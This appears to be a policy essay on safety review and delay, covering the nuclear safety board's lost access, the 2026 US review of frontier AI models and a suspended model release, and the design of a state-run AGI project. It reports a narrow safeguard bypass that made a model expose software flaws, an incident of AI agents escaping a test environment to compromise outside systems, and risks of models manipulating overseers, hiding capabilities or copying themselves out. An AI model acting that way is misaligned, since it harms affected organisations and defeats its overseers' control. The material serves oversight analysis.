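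Two outside assessments in 2018 found that conflict among the board's members was making it less effective. By 2025 the board had fixed most of the problems they listed, but it lost its quorum of three when its chair retired that January. Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025) reports that another member's term ended that October, which left only Patricia Lee, a specialist in radiation protection. Without a quorum the board cannot issue formal recommendations, and its most recent one dates from January 2024. Staff can still inspect sites and demand reports, because the departing members delegated that power. Money does not seem to be the main problem, since the president's budget requests for 2026 and 2027 would each give the board $45 million, slightly more than it had in 2025.

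The board's access then got much worse. It had no refusals to report to Congress for the first half of 2025, according to DNFSB (2025). In its July report to Congress, DNFSB (2026), the board listed eight refusals for the first half of 2026 and called its difficulties "the most significant in its history". Officials had stopped inviting its staff to a regular call about safety across the weapons sites, withheld schedules of hazardous experiments in Nevada, and refused to share the technical reviews behind two permanent exemptions from safety rules at Pantex, saying the reviews were for internal use. As the board describes them, none of the eight occurred because somebody lacked a clearance.

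The refusals have already stopped some evaluation. Board staff wanted to check the electrical testers that workers at Pantex use on nuclear explosives, because a faulty tester could send current into a weapon. They asked for 33 documents. In March 2026, after two meetings, officials paused their cooperation while they considered whether the board had jurisdiction.

In a memo dated the day before, two senior officials had told managers to refer to headquarters any request that might exceed the board's authority. The memo is attached to an April letter from DNFSB (2026) to the Secretary. In it, the department argues that the board's role is advisory and that it has no authority over facilities that are not both nuclear and for defence. The department also argues that the president and the Secretary are entitled to deliberate in private, and that the safety of atomic weapons is outside the board's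 remit.

The memo is right that the board's role is advisory and limited to defence nuclear facilities. Its argument about weapons is weaker, because the sentence after the one it relies on entitles the board to any information about atomic weapons that it needs for its work. The law also requires access to whatever "the Board considers necessary", and it already forbids the board to publish confidential deliberations. The Secretary had not answered the April letter by July. In November, *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reported that the board still lacked full access to the Nevada site.

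In August 2026 the department announced Project Velocity, which revised 46 of its own directives and cancelled four. It presented this as a move from procedural compliance to accountability for performance, which makes sense in principle. But in a letter on the website of the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), lawmakers complained that the changes also eliminate standard reporting of incidents and injuries. If so, the department will find it harder to tell how well its contractors perform.

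### What secrecy protects

The Army was right to worry about spies during the war. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, was giving the Soviet Union details of the bomb's design. Each additional person at Oak Ridge who understood the work could have done the same, and the Army could not have undone a leak.

Information about a nuclear programme's weaknesses can be as sensitive as its weapon designs. A saboteur could use a public description of how to make a warhead detonate in a fire, or of which building's sprinklers would fail. Publishing a drug's side effects carries less risk, because it helps doctors avoid them and hardly anyone would want to cause them. A government might reasonably keep a flaw in a weapon or facility secret, at least until engineers have fixed it.

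But a programme can keep its designs secret without hiding every danger. Feynman explained at Oak Ridge why uranium must be kept apart without describing how to build a bomb. The Drell panel published its main conclusions without the classified details, and the safety board reports every week on some of the most sensitive sites in the country. The Soviet authorities could presumably have told Chernobyl's operators why they needed 15 rods in the core without helping an enemy.

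Cleared review can also be better than public review in some ways. Cleared reviewers can read the files and question the designers, so even three of them may find a great deal, as the Drell panel did. Even a clever outsider has almost no chance of finding a flaw in a warhead's design without access to it.

### What cleared review loses

Three reviewers may still miss flaws that a larger group would find. Suppose, for illustration, that each reviewer has a 5% chance of noticing a particular flaw, independently of the others. Three reviewers would have a 14% chance of finding it, and 50 would have a 92% chance. To do as well as the 50, each of the three would need a 57% chance. Better access might achieve that for some flaws. It is less likely to help with a flaw that requires an unusual speciality, because whoever chooses the reviewers would have to know in advance which speciality to include.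 Cleared experts have also often trained in the same few laboratories, so they may miss the same things.

Secrecy also makes it harder to check a reviewer's work. Kidder had estimated that adding modern safety features to three types of missile warhead would take 10 to 20 nuclear tests, which mattered to Congress because it was debating whether to ban testing. In 1991, three senators wrote to the director of Livermore asking him to have the estimate reconsidered, and Kidder himself reconsidered it. Circumstances had changed, so asking him to update his figures was reasonable, but few other people could have done the work. Independent scientists would need clearances to repeat a classified experiment they doubted, such as a secret test of an AI model.

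Reviewers who find a problem may also struggle to get anyone to act on it. The safety board depends on publicity because it can't give orders. In 2018 it held public hearings about the department's order, and Congress changed the law 19 months after the order came out. Publicity has achieved less so far in 2026, but the board can still publicly list what officials have refused to show it. If its findings were classified, it could complain only to people with clearances, many of whom would work for the organisation it was complaining about.

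## US government review of frontier AI models in 2026

The US government spent the summer of 2026 setting up a partly classified review of frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. The review is voluntary, and officials get at most 30 days with a model before its developer starts sharing it. While officials were designing the review, the Commerce Department used a different legal power to make one company withdraw two models for most of June. Because so much remains secret, it is easier to determine how long the government held up these models than whether anyone became safer.

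### The order of 2 June

On 2 June President Donald Trump signed an executive order titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Most of it concerns defending computer networks, but section 3 covers new AI models and gave officials 60 days to create a classified process for measuring a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", such as its ability to find and exploit flaws in software. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying and helps protect military networks, would set the threshold at which a model became a "covered frontier model".

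Officials also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer could ask whether a model it was still building would be covered, and could give the government access to the model for up to 30 days. The developer and officials would then choose "trusted partners" to get the model early, partly so that critical services could strengthen their defences. By its own terms, Section 3 cannot be used to create any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models.

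An earlier draft asked for 90 days. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the administration dropped it two weeks before the signing because companies complained of overregulation. In the toy model's first example, cutting full-time evaluation from 90 days to 30 lowers the chance of averting harm from 75% to 41%. However, the 30 days end when the developer shares the model with trusted partners, which may be some time before general sale. If testers keep their access during that time, they could have more than 30 days.

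More importantly, the order gives government testers no power to delay a release, so a developer who disagrees with them can release the model anyway. In 1960, by contrast, Kelsey could stop the FDA's sixty-day clock by declaring an application incomplete. The order also defines covered models only by their cyber capabilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help somebody make a biological weapon would not be covered.

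### Three days on sale

The AI developer Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, using the same underlying model with different safeguards. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Only a small group of partners could use it, for defensive work. Fable 5 was for everyone, so Anthropic gave it stronger safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests.

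According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff together spent thousands of hours trying to break these safeguards in the weeks before the launch. None of them found a "universal jailbreak", a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour. A person close to Anthropic said that the government had approved the release, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

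Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower way around Fable 5's safeguards. They used it to get the model to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit a flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told the Treasury Secretary about it, and a day of hurried discussions followed.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. From then on, it needed a licence to give any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model in the United States or abroad. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

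Only ten days earlier, Trump had ruled out using section 3 to require licences. Lutnick instead used a power in a 2018 export-control law. An expert consulted by Reuters said the department had never used that power before. It is unclear whether the law applies. As Harvard Law Review explains, the courts have not settled whether an AI company "exports" anything when its model answers a foreigner's question. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, arguing that the government had exceeded its authority.

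### Why the government acted

Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the danger and that officials had described their evidence only verbally. When it tested other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried could reproduce the single demonstration. Anthropic thought the government had misunderstood the evidence. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would essentially stop all new releases, but said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and open legal process.

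Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks" (S&P Global, 2026). He would not confirm or deny that Jassy had contacted the White House. Asked whether his bureau had analysed the models, he said such assessments were the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Other departments had not reviewed the decision, and he said the law did not require them to.

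These accounts are partly compatible. A bypass that reveals only ordinary flaws could still be a warning if the underlying model is unusually dangerous, and officials who feared a worse bypass had some reason to act before anyone found it. But Anthropic reports that CAISI later tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is right, either the government's own specialists did not share Lutnick's concern or he acted before they had finished testing. The source for CAISI's view is the company it was assessing, so the claim deserves some caution.

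Amazon's motives are also hard to judge. Its AI models compete with Anthropic's, but it sells access to Anthropic's models too, so the shutdown cost it business.

### What eighteen days produced

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of organisations to use Mythos 5 again, writing that "appropriate safeguards" were in place, as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. On 30 June, he withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 returned the next day, but Mythos 5 remained limited to approved partners.

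The main technical result was a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic expects anything that gets through to be too vague to help an attacker, and its monitoring might detect someone making 100 attempts.

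Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to its models and safeguards, lend them staff and computing power, and quickly report serious bypasses. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a common scale for how serious a bypass is, which nobody had an agreed way to judge on 12 June. The scale would be based on how much the bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily somebody could turn it into an attack, and how hard it is to discover.

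The underlying model did not change. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* points out that Fable 5 can still find the flaws in Amazon's report, and that a filter tuned to one known technique does nothing about unknown ones. Anthropic expects people to find more bypasses. If Anthropic is also right that older models could do everything in the report, blocking this technique prevented very little harm. The promises about future testing may turn out to be more useful than the filter.

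People spent much of the 18 days on evaluation, whereas Fermi spent months waiting for his research money. But Anthropic's account of the work concentrates on one technique. Reviewers of the 737 MAX had far more time, because the plane was grounded for 616 days, and they were examining the whole aircraft. They started with MCAS and went on to find a dangerous computer fault and badly placed wiring.

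The withdrawal may also have made some people less safe. Mythos 5's users were supposed to find flaws in important software so that others could fix them, and they had to work without it for two weeks. Attackers could still use every other model that Anthropic found capable of the same tasks. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions.

### Rasser's alternative

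Martijn Rasser works on technology policy at the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) objects more to how the government reached its conclusion than to the conclusion itself. One company reported privately to a cabinet secretary, officials decided in private, and the public never saw an independent check or a written finding. He does not think Anthropic's claims deserve automatic trust either.

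Rasser mentions the suspicion that the government was retaliating against Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk in March, after it sought limits on how its models would be used. Rasser's argument does not depend on it. Even if officials had good technical evidence, he thinks they needed a standard way to test it and something milder than switching off a product worldwide.

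He wants Congress to create an agency that would review frontier models for 30 days before release and publish written findings. If somebody reported an urgent danger, the agency would have 72 hours to check the claim and could impose a temporary remedy. It would then have 30 days to justify the remedy in writing. If it missed its deadlines, the remedy would lapse. A narrow bypass might require only a patch and closer monitoring, while an acute threat could lead to an emergency order.

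After losing *Thresher*, the Navy limited how deep its submarines could dive instead of keeping them all in port. A similar measure for Fable 5 might have been to block its cybersecurity features for a few days while specialists examined Amazon's report. Separating those features from ordinary programming would have been hard, since programmers routinely look for flaws in code, but the model would have remained available for everything else.

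Seventy-two hours is very little time to judge a frontier model. Rasser replies that the agency would be checking one specific claim against results from its earlier review. Such a check seems reasonable for a bypass like Amazon's, which testers could try on several models in an afternoon. It would work less well for a claim that a model was deceiving its developers, because there might be no agreed test to repeat.

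Money and staff would also be a problem. Rasser puts CAISI at roughly 30 employees, with about $30 million in total funding since 2024, which he says is around a tenth of what its British counterpart spends. He cites an estimate that a properly equipped centre would need about $84 million a year. CAISI has still completed more than 40 evaluations and has testing agreements with five leading developers.

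Critics argue that companies or politicians would capture such an agency. Rasser replies that the current arrangement, in which the outcome depends on who can phone a cabinet secretary, is already worse. He proposes fixed terms for the agency's leaders, protected funding and several competing outside evaluators. He is probably right that the current arrangement is worse, but the nuclear safety board suggests that these protections have limits. Congress gave that board fixed terms and a legal right to information, yet in 2026 it had only one member left and officials were refusing its requests.

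### The unpublished framework

The White House finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline but did not publish it. The order had classified the tests and the threshold for covered models, but not the framework itself. An official conceded this to Axios but said it "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had commented on a draft.

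Some of the framework's contents became public after officials briefed companies on 4 August. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either phrase. During the review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees could use it and detailed logs of who did. Various officials would take part, with no single office in charge.

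Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the planned release version. This makes the results more relevant, since safeguards and capabilities can change late in development. But it also means testers start when the developer has finished most of its work and probably has a launch date in mind. Drug reviewers seem to have done worse when hurrying to meet a deadline, and Lockheed Martin was told in 2013 that it was too late to change the F-35's engine.

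The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within hours because it or its partners controlled the computers the model ran on. The developer of an open model cannot take back copies that others have downloaded, so a review before release would matter more for an open model than for a closed one of equal ability. One practical reason for the exclusion is that many leading open models come from Chinese developers, who would be unlikely to volunteer. By 5 August officials were considering whether to extend the framework to open models, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026).

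Officials defended the secrecy by citing national security and noting that the document was still changing. Neil Chilson, who leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told The Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the test. Developers could otherwise train a model to do well on it or to hide what it can do. But he saw "no good reason to hide how the program works". Companies can't prepare for rules they don't know, and outsiders can't tell whether officials apply them equally.

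Semafor reported in September that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right had sent the White House a letter asking it to publish the framework. It was still secret on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By then the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued for the text under the Freedom of Information Act, as it explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The government soon handed over 132 pages. Officials had blacked out almost everything on the samples that the AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus posted in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026).

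On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 most relevant records. It did have to list them, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the list:

- The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July.
- A draft executive order from May, also seven pages long, is the record that officials cited for the programme's legal authority.
- The other 28 records are messages to AI companies, dated from 25 June to 17 September, which identify trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before its release.

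The government withheld the framework partly under an exemption for classified information. That is hard to reconcile with what the official said in August, that the framework was unclassified, unless it has been classified since or contains a few classified passages. The government also argued that no part of the seven pages could be released separately. As of early November, no court appeared to have ruled on these arguments.

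### Keeping models from British testers

In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said the government wanted to make American systems secure before anyone shared the models with partners. The official also said the request was made "because they're American companies", and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

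Anthropic appears to have complied. It did not give the institute Mythos 5.1, a successor to Mythos 5, and announced that only certain American organisations could use it. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have access.

Testing at home first makes some sense. If a model can find serious flaws in American power stations or banks, each additional copy gives spies another chance to steal it. But the institute had tested Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch, and no public evidence suggests that this caused a leak. The request also made the institute wait for CAISI, which has far less money if Rasser's figures are right.

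The loss depends on how long companies are willing to wait. At the discovery rate used in the toy model, one team has a 45% chance of finding a flaw in 30 days. Two equally good teams working independently at the same time would have a 70% chance. If they worked one after the other, they would need 60 days to do as well. A company that released its model straight after the American review would get no British testing beforehand.

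### What a published test could reveal

Outsiders can learn much more from a full report of a test than from its verdict. Suppose a government institute has a new model attack a well-protected simulated company network, and the model breaks in and takes control in every run without human help. Suppose the institute then publishes everything except the details an attacker could use.

The report could also give reasons to interpret the result cautiously. The testers may have switched off the model's safeguards and so measured capabilities that an ordinary customer might not be able to use. The network may have had no one defending it during the attack, or a setup mistake may have given the model too much initial access. A reader who saw only a rating of "dangerous" could not take these conditions into account, and a rival laboratory would not know what to change when repeating the test.

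If the institute had published the same test for earlier models, outsiders could also see how quickly models were improving. For example, if the developer's previous model, released a few months before, had failed every time, anyone relying on a fixed threshold for dangerous capabilities could conclude that the threshold might soon be out of date. The NSA's threshold may well keep up, since the order requires officials to maintain the tests, but nobody without access can check.

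Readers could also compare the results with the developer's own rating of the model's risk. An outside test might confirm that a model is as dangerous as the company warned, or show that it is more dangerous than the company claimed. FAA engineers might have contradicted Boeing's rating of MCAS in this way if they had run their own tests.

Such a report need not help anyone break into a real network, and it could prompt a company or government to strengthen its defences. Criminals would learn from it which models to try, though they would probably find that out anyway.

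### What the American reviews found

CAISI used to publish reports on some of the models it tested. In June, Trump administration officials told it to pause them while they put the order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites reporting by the Wall Street Journal. The centre has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and officials have asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) presents this as a threat to the centre's independence. Reporting directly to the White House might help a serious warning reach someone who can act on it, which did not happen the night before *Challenger*'s launch. It also gives people who want American AI to advance quickly an early chance to object to the testers' findings.

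The 28 messages to AI companies show that the programme was operating over the summer. But there seems to be no public account of what government testers found in any model released since July, how many days they spent on it, or whether a finding led a company to change or postpone a release. Anthropic restricted Mythos 5.1 to American organisations while it coordinated with the government, but the only official explanation, protecting American systems first, would apply to any powerful model regardless of its test results.

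Without that information, nobody outside can tell whether the review works. If the next ten models all pass and come out on time, skilled testers may have found nothing seriously wrong, or found problems that the companies quietly fixed. But the tests may also have been too weak to detect anything, or the companies may have ignored the results. These cases would look the same from outside, much as Ontario's compliance rates looked the same whether or not surgical teams were having the conversations on the checklist. Even a long run of releases without a disaster would be weak evidence that the review works, because the Shuttle also flew many missions safely before a disaster.

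The government could make the review much easier to judge, without revealing any test questions, by publishing how many days testers had with each model, how many serious problems they reported, and whether the developer changed anything as a result. Carpenter and colleagues needed the FDA's published approval dates and later warnings to study whether its deadlines led to unsafe approvals. A 30-day limit on AI testing raises the same question, but researchers so far have no data to answer it.

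## What the delays of a state-run AGI project would consist of

The US review of frontier models lasts at most 30 days and covers models that companies have built. If the government built a model itself, it could test the model for as long as it liked. But it would also have to follow federal rules for hiring, purchasing and approvals, and most of the time spent on those tasks would involve no testing.

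### Where the time would go

Suppose the US government sets up an AGI project in 2027, with staff from the leading companies, classified computer clusters and an annual budget from Congress. The project would need to hire researchers and get them security clearances. The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, wants agencies to fill a job in under 80 days. A 2004 law set a goal of deciding 90% of clearance applications within an average of 60 days, though top-secret clearances have often taken several times as long. Officials spend the clearance period investigating the applicants, including their finances and foreign contacts, which doesn't require anyone to examine the model.

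The project would also have to buy chips, electricity and software. If a losing bidder protests a contract, GAO has 100 days to decide the case, and work on the contract usually has to wait. Buyers might ask for test results on a product, but they would have little reason to study a model the project was building for itself.

Before anyone uses a computer system for classified work, an official must sign an authorization to operate. Security specialists first look for ways an intruder could get in. This contributes to safety because it might stop a spy from stealing the model's weights. But the specialists could still approve a secure computer running a model that deceives its developers.

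Funding follows a yearly cycle. The president is due to send Congress a budget request in early February for the fiscal year that starts on 1 October, about eight months later. If Congress passes only a stopgap budget, agencies usually can't start new programmes.

Sign-off by other agencies could be useful if officials spend the wait evaluating the model, rather than spending three weeks negotiating the wording of a memo. For example, nuclear weapons experts could test whether the model could help someone build a bomb before their department agrees to its use.

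| Step | Official duration | Does anyone examine the model? | Does it slow safety researchers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Target of under 80 days | No | Yes |
| Security clearances | Goal of 60 days on average | No | Yes, especially outsiders |
| Procurement | Up to 100 days for a protest | Rarely | Yes, if they need the equipment |
| Approval of computer systems | No single figure | No, only the computers | Yes |
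| Budget | About 8 months from request to start of year | No | Yes |
| Interagency sign-off | No single figure | Sometimes | Only if they must wait for it |

Safety researchers would wait in the same queues as everyone else, and some would wait longer. Many work at universities or nonprofits and have never held a clearance, and foreign citizens generally can't get one. Suppose that only a quarter of the evaluators have clearances when the project finishes its first model, and that *r* in the toy model falls in proportion, from 0.02 to 0.005 per day. After 90 days of full-time evaluation, the chance of averting harm would be 33% instead of 75%. The smaller team would need 360 days to reach 75%.

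A shortage of people with security clearances might slow development much less than it weakens supervision. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) divides the automation of AI research into three stages and places the industry in the middle one, where AI does most of the work and people supervise. AI models don't need background checks, so a project with few cleared staff could keep building its next model, and the main shortage would be of people to supervise the work.

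### Why the delay might not occur

A government in a hurry could exempt its project from many of these rules. Aschenbrenner expects the government to build at record speed, and the people who discussed the Forethought note disagreed about whether a central project would be slow. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that the Defense Production Act lets the president make companies accept contracts needed for national defence, although experts dispute how far this power extends.

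The Pentagon's leaders are already trying to remove most of the delays in the table. On 9 January, Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy memo for the Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself. He described military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and told officials to eliminate "blockers" in data sharing, authorizations to operate, testing and certification, contracting, and hiring. A Barrier Removal Board would meet monthly and could waive any requirement not set by statute.

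In the same memo, Hegseth planned to use funds that Congress had already provided, so the first projects would not have to wait for a new budget. He also ordered the whole department to use special hiring and pay powers. An office that refused a request for data from the department's chief AI office would have seven days to justify the refusal. The memo contains no plan to speed up security clearances, so these might still cause a long delay.

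Hegseth also wanted the military to have the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. He ordered metrics for how fast the department deploys AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions. He also ordered benchmarks for "model objectivity", but the memo has no equivalent order to measure how often the systems fail or behave dangerously.

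In the memo, Hegseth ranked the danger of moving too slowly above "the risks of imperfect alignment." He did not define alignment. If he meant it as AI researchers do, he accepted a higher risk of AI misbehaving. If he meant agreement between offices, as officials often do, he accepted that a project might go ahead before everyone responsible had agreed.

Many of these barriers probably deserve to go. Once one office has checked the security of a computer system, repeating the paperwork in a second office adds little. But Hegseth put testing on the same list. In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said the department now treats barriers in testing, contracting and data sharing as "operational risks". A legal commentary, *Governance as a “Blocker”*, argues that the memo presents oversight and speed as a zero-sum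 trade-off and makes oversight a negotiable exception. Hegseth had already ordered deep cuts to the staff of the military's operational test office, which fits this criticism.

The memo is limited evidence about an AGI project because it mostly concerns using AI that companies have built, and the Barrier Removal Board cannot waive a law. According to *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, both congressional armed services committees also put provisions on AI governance, oversight and assessment into their defence bills for 2026. Still, the Pentagon's leaders are trying hard to move quickly on AI, and anyone who expects it to be slow has to explain why they would fail.

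### Using a model before its release

Even if the delay occurs, it may come too late, because developers can use a model long before they release it. For example, a project might finish training a model on 1 March, put it to work on AI research the next day, and keep it from military users until 1 September while reviewers examine it. By then the model would have spent six months writing code, perhaps for the model that will replace it, and its first use would have been delayed by only one day.

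Merrell did something similar when it gave thalidomide to doctors during the FDA's review. AI can be dangerous even without outside users. Hastings-Woodhouse lists several harms that could occur during training or internal use. Spies could steal the model's weights, its developers could misuse it, or it could manipulate the people overseeing it. It could also speed up AI research until nobody could monitor the work, or copy itself to computers outside the project's control.

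Testing can itself cause harm. Barkett and colleagues cite OpenAI's report of a July 2026 incident in which AI agents the company was evaluating escaped their test environment and compromised another organisation's live systems. A longer evaluation in the same environment would have given the agents more time to escape.

Anthropic's recent decisions show how the two kinds of delay differ. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause limits what customers can do with new models. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable, and it has postponed the main training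 of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. These last two measures delay development, and only they reduce the risk that a flawed model helps build its successor.

### A design for a single project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralise AGI development, and asks how a centralised project could reduce its risks. The paper, which draws on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, announces four priorities but sets out three. The project should keep measuring how hard alignment is, stay able to give up on building AGI quickly if it can't do so safely, and plan from the start for what happens after AGI exists. Seven safety features follow:

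| Feature | What it involves | Does it turn waiting into evaluation? | Does it give stopping authority? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Technical teams report test results at set intervals, after large increases in computing power, and when a dangerous capability appears | Yes | No |
| Pause protocols | Any technical employee can halt a training run, and teams must argue that it is safe to continue | Yes | Yes |
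| Board oversight | Technical experts approve or refuse large training runs and internal uses | Yes | Yes |
| Audit and risk monitoring | One team checks safety practices and another estimates the chance of catastrophe | Yes | No |
| Geopolitics division | Analysts track rivals and plan for crises | No | No |
| Verification project | Engineers develop ways to check that countries obey limits on AI | No | No |
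| Automated research plan | The board limits what AI researchers may do and how far they may speed up the work | Partly | Through the board |

The board and the pause protocols matter most. At each checkpoint, technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe for a particular use. The board would vote before the main training run, after it, before any internal use, and before the model received new permissions. Going ahead would require a supermajority. The vote before internal use closes the gap between release and internal use, since a model could not start work the day after its training ended. The process also puts the burden of proof on those who want to proceed, as the FDA did with Merrell.

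For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse borrows an idea from Toyota, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the production line. A junior researcher who saw something alarming would call a designated senior colleague, who would stop the training run without asking anyone else. That colleague would not interact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The researcher might have to justify the pause within an hour, and longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, with the board making the final decision.

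Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that a saboteur could abuse this power. The paper offers a weaker version in which staff request a pause and a risk team quickly reviews the request. But the stronger version seems unlikely to cause much delay. One needless hour-long pause a week would take up about 0.6% of a training run's time, plus the time needed to restart. A few groundless pauses would also give the staff practice at stopping.

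The safety case is the harder problem. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet write a complete one for a model much more advanced than today's, and that researchers may not learn how before such a model becomes possible. A project that obeyed its own rules would then have to stop, perhaps for a long time. The paper says that following its protocols would delay AGI and that the project should prepare for this. As with Kelsey's objections to thalidomide, the delay would result from missing evidence and would end when somebody produced it.

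Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give the AGI project's board binding powers, but would choose its members in much the same way as those of the nuclear safety board, where most seats are now vacant. An empty AGI board could not approve anything, so the project would have to stop. The government would then have a strong reason to fill the seats or change the law, and might not tolerate the delay if it thought it was losing a race.

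A single national project would have the clear advantage that it could set one threshold for stopping without regard to American rivals. Anthropic's safety policy, by contrast, as it stood when Hastings-Woodhouse wrote, allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less cautious competitor pulled ahead. The project's leaders would still worry about China, so the paper proposes that the people who assess Chinese progress should work separately from the people building AGI, who might exaggerate that progress to justify going faster.

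### How the rules might weaken

Rules like these can stay on paper while people get used to exceptions. Barkett and colleagues draw four mechanisms from research on organisational failure and find them in the *Challenger* accident, the crashes of the 737 MAX, and the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. They argue that all four are already present in AI companies:

- **Production pressure** makes safety work look like an obstacle. Competition between companies, and between the US and China, means that people who want caution must persuade those who want speed.
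- **False assurance from prior success** treats the absence of disaster as proof of safety. If a company releases a model and nothing terrible happens, people trust both the model and the tests it passed.
- **Structural secrecy** keeps warnings from the people who could act on them, even when nobody is hiding anything. Safety researchers, product teams and executives work separately and see different information.
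- **Erosion of independent oversight** occurs as regulators come to depend on the companies they watch. In AI, much of the expertise needed to judge a frontier model comes from building one.

At Three Mile Island, operators had learned to handle minor faults with informal, unreported workarounds. When several faults occurred together, the written procedures no longer described how people ran the plant. Staff on an AGI project could develop the same habit if they received hundreds of automated warnings a day and learned which ones they could ignore.

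Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove deviance is becoming normal in AI companies, because the full evidence appears only after a disaster. When a safety researcher resigns or a company revises its safety policy, standards may be slipping, or the company may be learning. Engineers can measure the erosion of an O-ring, but it is often unclear whether odd behaviour in an AI model is a fault. They also acknowledge that people in AI talk about these risks far more than people at NASA or Boeing did at a similar stage. They reply that awareness doesn't help much if the organisation stays the same, but admit that this is easier to assert than to verify.

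One proposed test of whether companies are learning or letting standards slip is to look at what precedes changes to their safety policies. If they are learning, the changes should follow new information about risks, whereas slipping standards should show up as more permissive rules after competitors' releases. Researchers could check this with the published versions of each policy, although a state-run project might classify its own.

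Barkett and colleagues also admit that their paper does not treat companies and governments separately, a weakness that matters most for a state-run project. Nationalising the work would end competition between American companies, which should reduce one source of production pressure. But the project would add classification to the ordinary barriers between teams, and the government would oversee its own work. If the four mechanisms operate as the paper describes, at least two would probably get worse.

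### Waiting while somebody looks

Several recent proposals for AI companies would combine a delay with examination, or at least put examiners in a position to use a delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) called for slower progress in AI capabilities and added that developers must make "wise use of the time we gain". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (November 2026) rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable but outlined a law for the most advanced developers.

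The proposed law, as Parekh summarises it, would require companies to assess a frontier model's risks whenever they started to train it or use it internally. The government or licensed testers would examine models and could block releases and internal training. Outside evaluators would work within the companies. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Companies could not train or deploy models above certain levels of capability unless safety and security had improved to match.

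In the toy model, 60 days of full-time evaluation gives a 63% chance of averting harm, and 90 days gives 75%. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would give only 22%. Safety and security researchers may use the new AI model during those 14 days, so the wait can at least consist of evaluation. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports Amodei saying that the wait could grow over time. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff into safety and security work, which might raise *r* as well.

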